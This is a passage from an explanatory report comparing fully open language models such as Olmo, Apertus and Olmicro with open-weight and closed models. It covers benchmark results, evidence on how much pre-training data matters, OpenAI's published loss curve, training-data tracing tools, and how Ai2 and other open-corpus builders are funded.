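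| Qwen 2.5 32B | Open-weight | 13.4 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 84.6 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek's R1 version of Qwen 32B | Open-weight | 56.3 | 79.5 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 26.7 |

Olmo 3.1 Think beats Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B by 7 points on the AIME mathematics test, but trails it by about 7 points on programming and 10 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. LLM360's K2-V2 has more than twice as many parameters as Olmo. It does better than Olmo on GPQA and MMLU but worse on mathematics and programming.

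Most of these differences are weak evidence about pre-training data. Qwen 2.5 32B and DeepSeek's version of it share the same pre-trained model, and therefore the same pre-training text. Alibaba then trained its version to hold a conversation, while DeepSeek trained the other on reasoning generated by its R1 model. DeepSeek's version scored 43 points higher on AIME and 17 higher on GPQA, but only 3 higher on MMLU and slightly lower on PopQA. AIME scores therefore depend mainly on what developers do after pre-training. The near-zero results for Apertus and Olmo 2 don't show that their pre-training text lacked mathematics, because their developers had not trained them to reason at length.

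PopQA depends more on what a model remembers from its training data, and Olmo 2 and Apertus have the two highest scores. Models seem to learn obscure facts from open web text at least as well as from undisclosed mixtures.

Base models allow a fairer comparison of the data, since they have not yet been through most of the later training. Ettinger and colleagues give these scores for the larger Olmo 3 and Qwen 2.5:

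| Type of test | Olmo 3 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 | 64.7 |
| Code | 39.7 | 48.3 |
| Science, multiple choice | 74.5 | 82.2 |
| Open-ended questions | 79.8 | 68.5 |

Olmo 3 is close to Qwen on mathematics, clearly behind on code and science, and well ahead on open-ended questions. Its training mix was three-quarters web pages and only about 7% code, all of it from openly licensed projects, which may explain some of these differences. Qwen may also have trained on more generated questions, which can raise multiple-choice scores on their own. Alibaba doesn't publish Qwen's training data, so nobody outside the company can check either explanation.

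### Where the gap comes from

Finished models differ in much besides their training text, so only controlled experiments like those in DCLM's contest can isolate its effect.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran such an experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public corpus and one published training recipe (the model's architecture and settings). They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Replacing the 2019 corpus, OpenWebText, with newer ones up to Ultra-FineWeb cut the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12. Replacing GPT-2's recipe with newer ones up to OLMo 2's cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut compute by a factor of about 44.

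This is good evidence that public data has improved faster than public model design, but only for small models. The largest runs took 10^19 operations, about a hundred-thousandth of what the larger Olmo 3 needed. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which tolerate bad text better. They also think the main value of better designs was to make much larger runs possible, which a small test can't measure. Ultra-FineWeb's builders also chose their good examples by whether those examples raised benchmark scores, so some of the twelvefold gain may come from text that suits benchmarks.

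**Size and amount of text.** *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, describes the newest fully open models. Ai2 trained the five models with one recipe, increasing the pre-training text from 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens as model size rose from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Their average score on the Olmo 3 test suite rose from 27.4 for the smallest to 56.5 for the largest.

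The largest Olmicro almost matched Hugging Face's fully open SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters and scored 56.7. It was trained on 5.27 trillion tokens over all its training stages, against 11.2 trillion for SmolLM3. The models also differ in design, so this doesn't show that Ai2's text is twice as good. Four-fifths of Olmicro's layers are recurrent, which means they carry a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports that an earlier model of this kind was about twice as data-efficient in some cases. A better architecture can thus partly make up for a shortage of text.

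Qwen 3 32B trained on about six times as many tokens as Olmo 3, which implies roughly 35 trillion tokens and, for models of equal size, six times the compute. The extra compute surely helped Qwen, but a recent result suggests that a difference of this size is not decisive. The company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for around $0.5 million. It then spent about $4 million on a run of roughly 10^24 operations, which produced a model that predicted unseen code, research papers and mathematics better than any open-weight base model Magic tested. Pre-training the larger Olmo 3 took about as much compute as that run, so an open project with the right recipe could afford to train a base model of that standard.

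Only the large companies can train models with and without their private text, so no public experiment isolates its effect. Indirect evidence suggests that news licences do little for benchmark scores. Fan and colleagues removed more than a thousand news publishers from a small model's training data, and its scores barely changed. Books may matter more, and builders of open datasets can't freely publish scans of books in copyright, such as those Anthropic trained on.

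*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) describes Nvidia's Nemotron models as a middle case, because Nvidia releases much of their data but not all of it. In Magic's tests, Nemotron 3 Ultra predicted private code about as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.203 bits per byte against 0.202, where lower is better) and predicted solutions to mathematical problems clearly better (0.619 against 0.678). Evidently, one of the best open-weight base models can be trained on mostly published data, although the unpublished part may have contributed more than its share of the data.

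Patel and Han assume that the large laboratories use a lot of synthetic data, but they did not test its effect. Ettinger and colleagues used very little of it to train Olmo 3 before the conversational stages. Synthetic data could explain part of Qwen's lead on multiple-choice questions, for the reason given above, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell how much.

Training after pre-training can add considerably to a model's capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. He credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever produced the good ones.

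Open builders are weak at later training. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the later training of the Olmo models until he left Ai2 in 2026, calls them "far from the frontier", even among models of similar size. He thinks fully open recipes for later training are about as far behind as they have ever been, and falling further behind. Weak later training is the cause with the clearest evidence, and a better pre-training corpus would do little to fix it.

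### The frontier is moving faster

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by two to five months, according to a Hugging Face estimate reported in *Open source* on the news feed AIAIAI.FYI. Fully open models are further behind, and developments in 2026 may have widened the gap.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pre-training loss for 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, each tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wanted to give developers a shared measure for deciding when to slow down, and accepted that the figures would also help competitors. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and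 by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

OpenAI's pre-training improved little before GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. Open corpora improved quickly over the same years, so fully open base models probably gained ground on OpenAI's between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's pre-training began to improve with GPT-5.3, so its advantage has presumably grown again.

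The measurements use a small test set, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, emphasises that loss also leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply.

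OpenAI has not published the methods behind the faster fall, so open builders can't tell how much of it comes from better text. The LessWrong user gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026 and applied the research and computing power it had accumulated. If so, the jump is partly a one-off, and open researchers could rediscover much of the research behind it in time. The compute would be harder to match. Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, so they could still have used up to a hundred times as much compute as the larger Olmo 3.

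The prospect is worse for open builders if AI systems are doing the research. Pachocki thinks these systems could bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. Data work suits automation well because a program can change a filter, train a small model, read the score and try again, a point Patel and Han credit to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Open builders can automate the same loop with DCLM's tools, but they have to pay for every trial. A thousand trials at DCLM's 1B scale would take 240,000 H100 hours, or $480,000 at $2 an hour, and the companies with the strongest AI researchers also have the most chips.

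Nobody can say exactly how far open base models are behind closed ones. OpenAI's test sample of code is private, so Ai2 can't test Olmo on it, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't release base versions of GPT or Claude.

### What only open data allows

Researchers can look up what a fully open model was trained on. Ai2's OLMoTrace does this for the Olmo models. It takes a model's answer, finds long runs of words that appear verbatim in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them. The search uses a suffix array, the sorted list that deduplication programs use to find repeated passages. Because the list is sorted, each step can halve the remaining range, so finding a passage among 6 trillion tokens takes about 43 steps.

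Suppose an Olmo model tells someone with a flat tyre to "hold it under water and watch for bubbles". If Marta's page was in the training data, OLMoTrace can display it, along with other pages that use the same words. The match doesn't prove that the model learned the advice from Marta, because it might have been trained on hundreds of similar sentences. The tool also misses any source that gave the same advice in different words. But the tool can quickly show whether an odd claim came from a hoax site, and a publisher could use it to check whether the model has copied an article.

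Open data also lets researchers check whether a model's training data contained test questions. Ettinger and colleagues describe experiments on open-weight models in which spurious rewards, which have nothing to do with whether an answer is right, improved scores as much as genuine ones. One explanation is that the models had already seen the test questions in earlier training, so almost any further training would bring the answers back. Researchers can't confirm this without the earlier data. Ettinger and colleagues therefore released Olmo 3 with a separate set of reinforcement learning problems that excludes anything overlapping with the earlier training text, so an improvement on those problems is more likely to be real.

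The third advantage is that others can repeat an experiment or change one part of it. For Olmicro, Ai2 released 1,707 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart. A researcher who wants to know when a model learns arithmetic can test the checkpoints in order. Someone who suspects that a certain data source harms the model can resume training from a checkpoint without that source. Training the smallest Olmicro from the beginning takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs. For laboratories with little compute, Ai2 also publishes samples of Olmo 3's data, such as one of 150 billion tokens.

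EleutherAI's Pythia models served the same purpose from 2023, but the largest scores about as well as random guessing on MMLU. Studies of memorization in such a weak model may not apply to current ones, so Ai2 built Olmo as a replacement. Yuan He, formerly of the University of Oxford, has already used Olmo in a study that traced a model's uneven handling of equivalent facts to how often names appeared in its pre-training text.

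### Who pays for open corpora

Few organisations build large open corpora or train models on them. Ai2, Hugging Face, the LLM360 project, Stanford's Marin and the Swiss universities behind Apertus account for most of the fully open models in this section. In an October 2026 lecture, Lambert listed important fully open releases, of which the latest was Olmo 3 in November 2025. His list of open-weight models has four entries for 2026, all Chinese.

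The final training run is the smaller part of the cost. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of that run at $2.75 million for the larger Olmo 3, which used 1,024 H100 chips for about 56 days. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. If that share applied to Olmo 3, the whole project would have cost about $15 million, before salaries. Ai2 argues that open projects get more from this spending because other teams can use their failed experiments, whereas companies keep theirs private.

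Much of Ai2's money comes from the estate of its founder, Paul Allen, through the Fund for Science and Technology. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia have also committed $75 million and $77 million, respectively, over five years for open models for scientific research. Together that is about $30 million a year, part of which pays for work on images, video and robotics. The new computing cluster started running in May 2026.

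Ai2 lost several leaders that spring. Ali Farhadi stepped down as chief executive in March, and the board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". He said the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace with companies that spend billions was the best use of donations. Microsoft then hired Farhadi, the former chief operating officer Sophie Lebrecht and the researchers Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Lambert had worked on Olmo 3.

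The institute is still productive. It expanded its collaboration with Hugging Face in August, and Olmicro was the first in a week of fully open releases in late November. But Olmicro's largest model has less than a tenth as many parameters as the larger Olmo 3 model, which fits Hilf's doubts about competing on scale.

The other large sponsor, Nvidia, has commercial reasons to help. Lambert, in *Interconnects*, explains that Nvidia gains if many organisations build models, because a few dominant customers could design their own chips and buy fewer of its products. This interest will probably outlast a single donor's enthusiasm, but it depends on Nvidia's management. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, Lambert called it a major setback for open models in the United States. Nvidia reinstated Huang less than two weeks later. Nvidia also wants people to run models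 on its chips, and an open-weight model serves that purpose as well as one with a published corpus.
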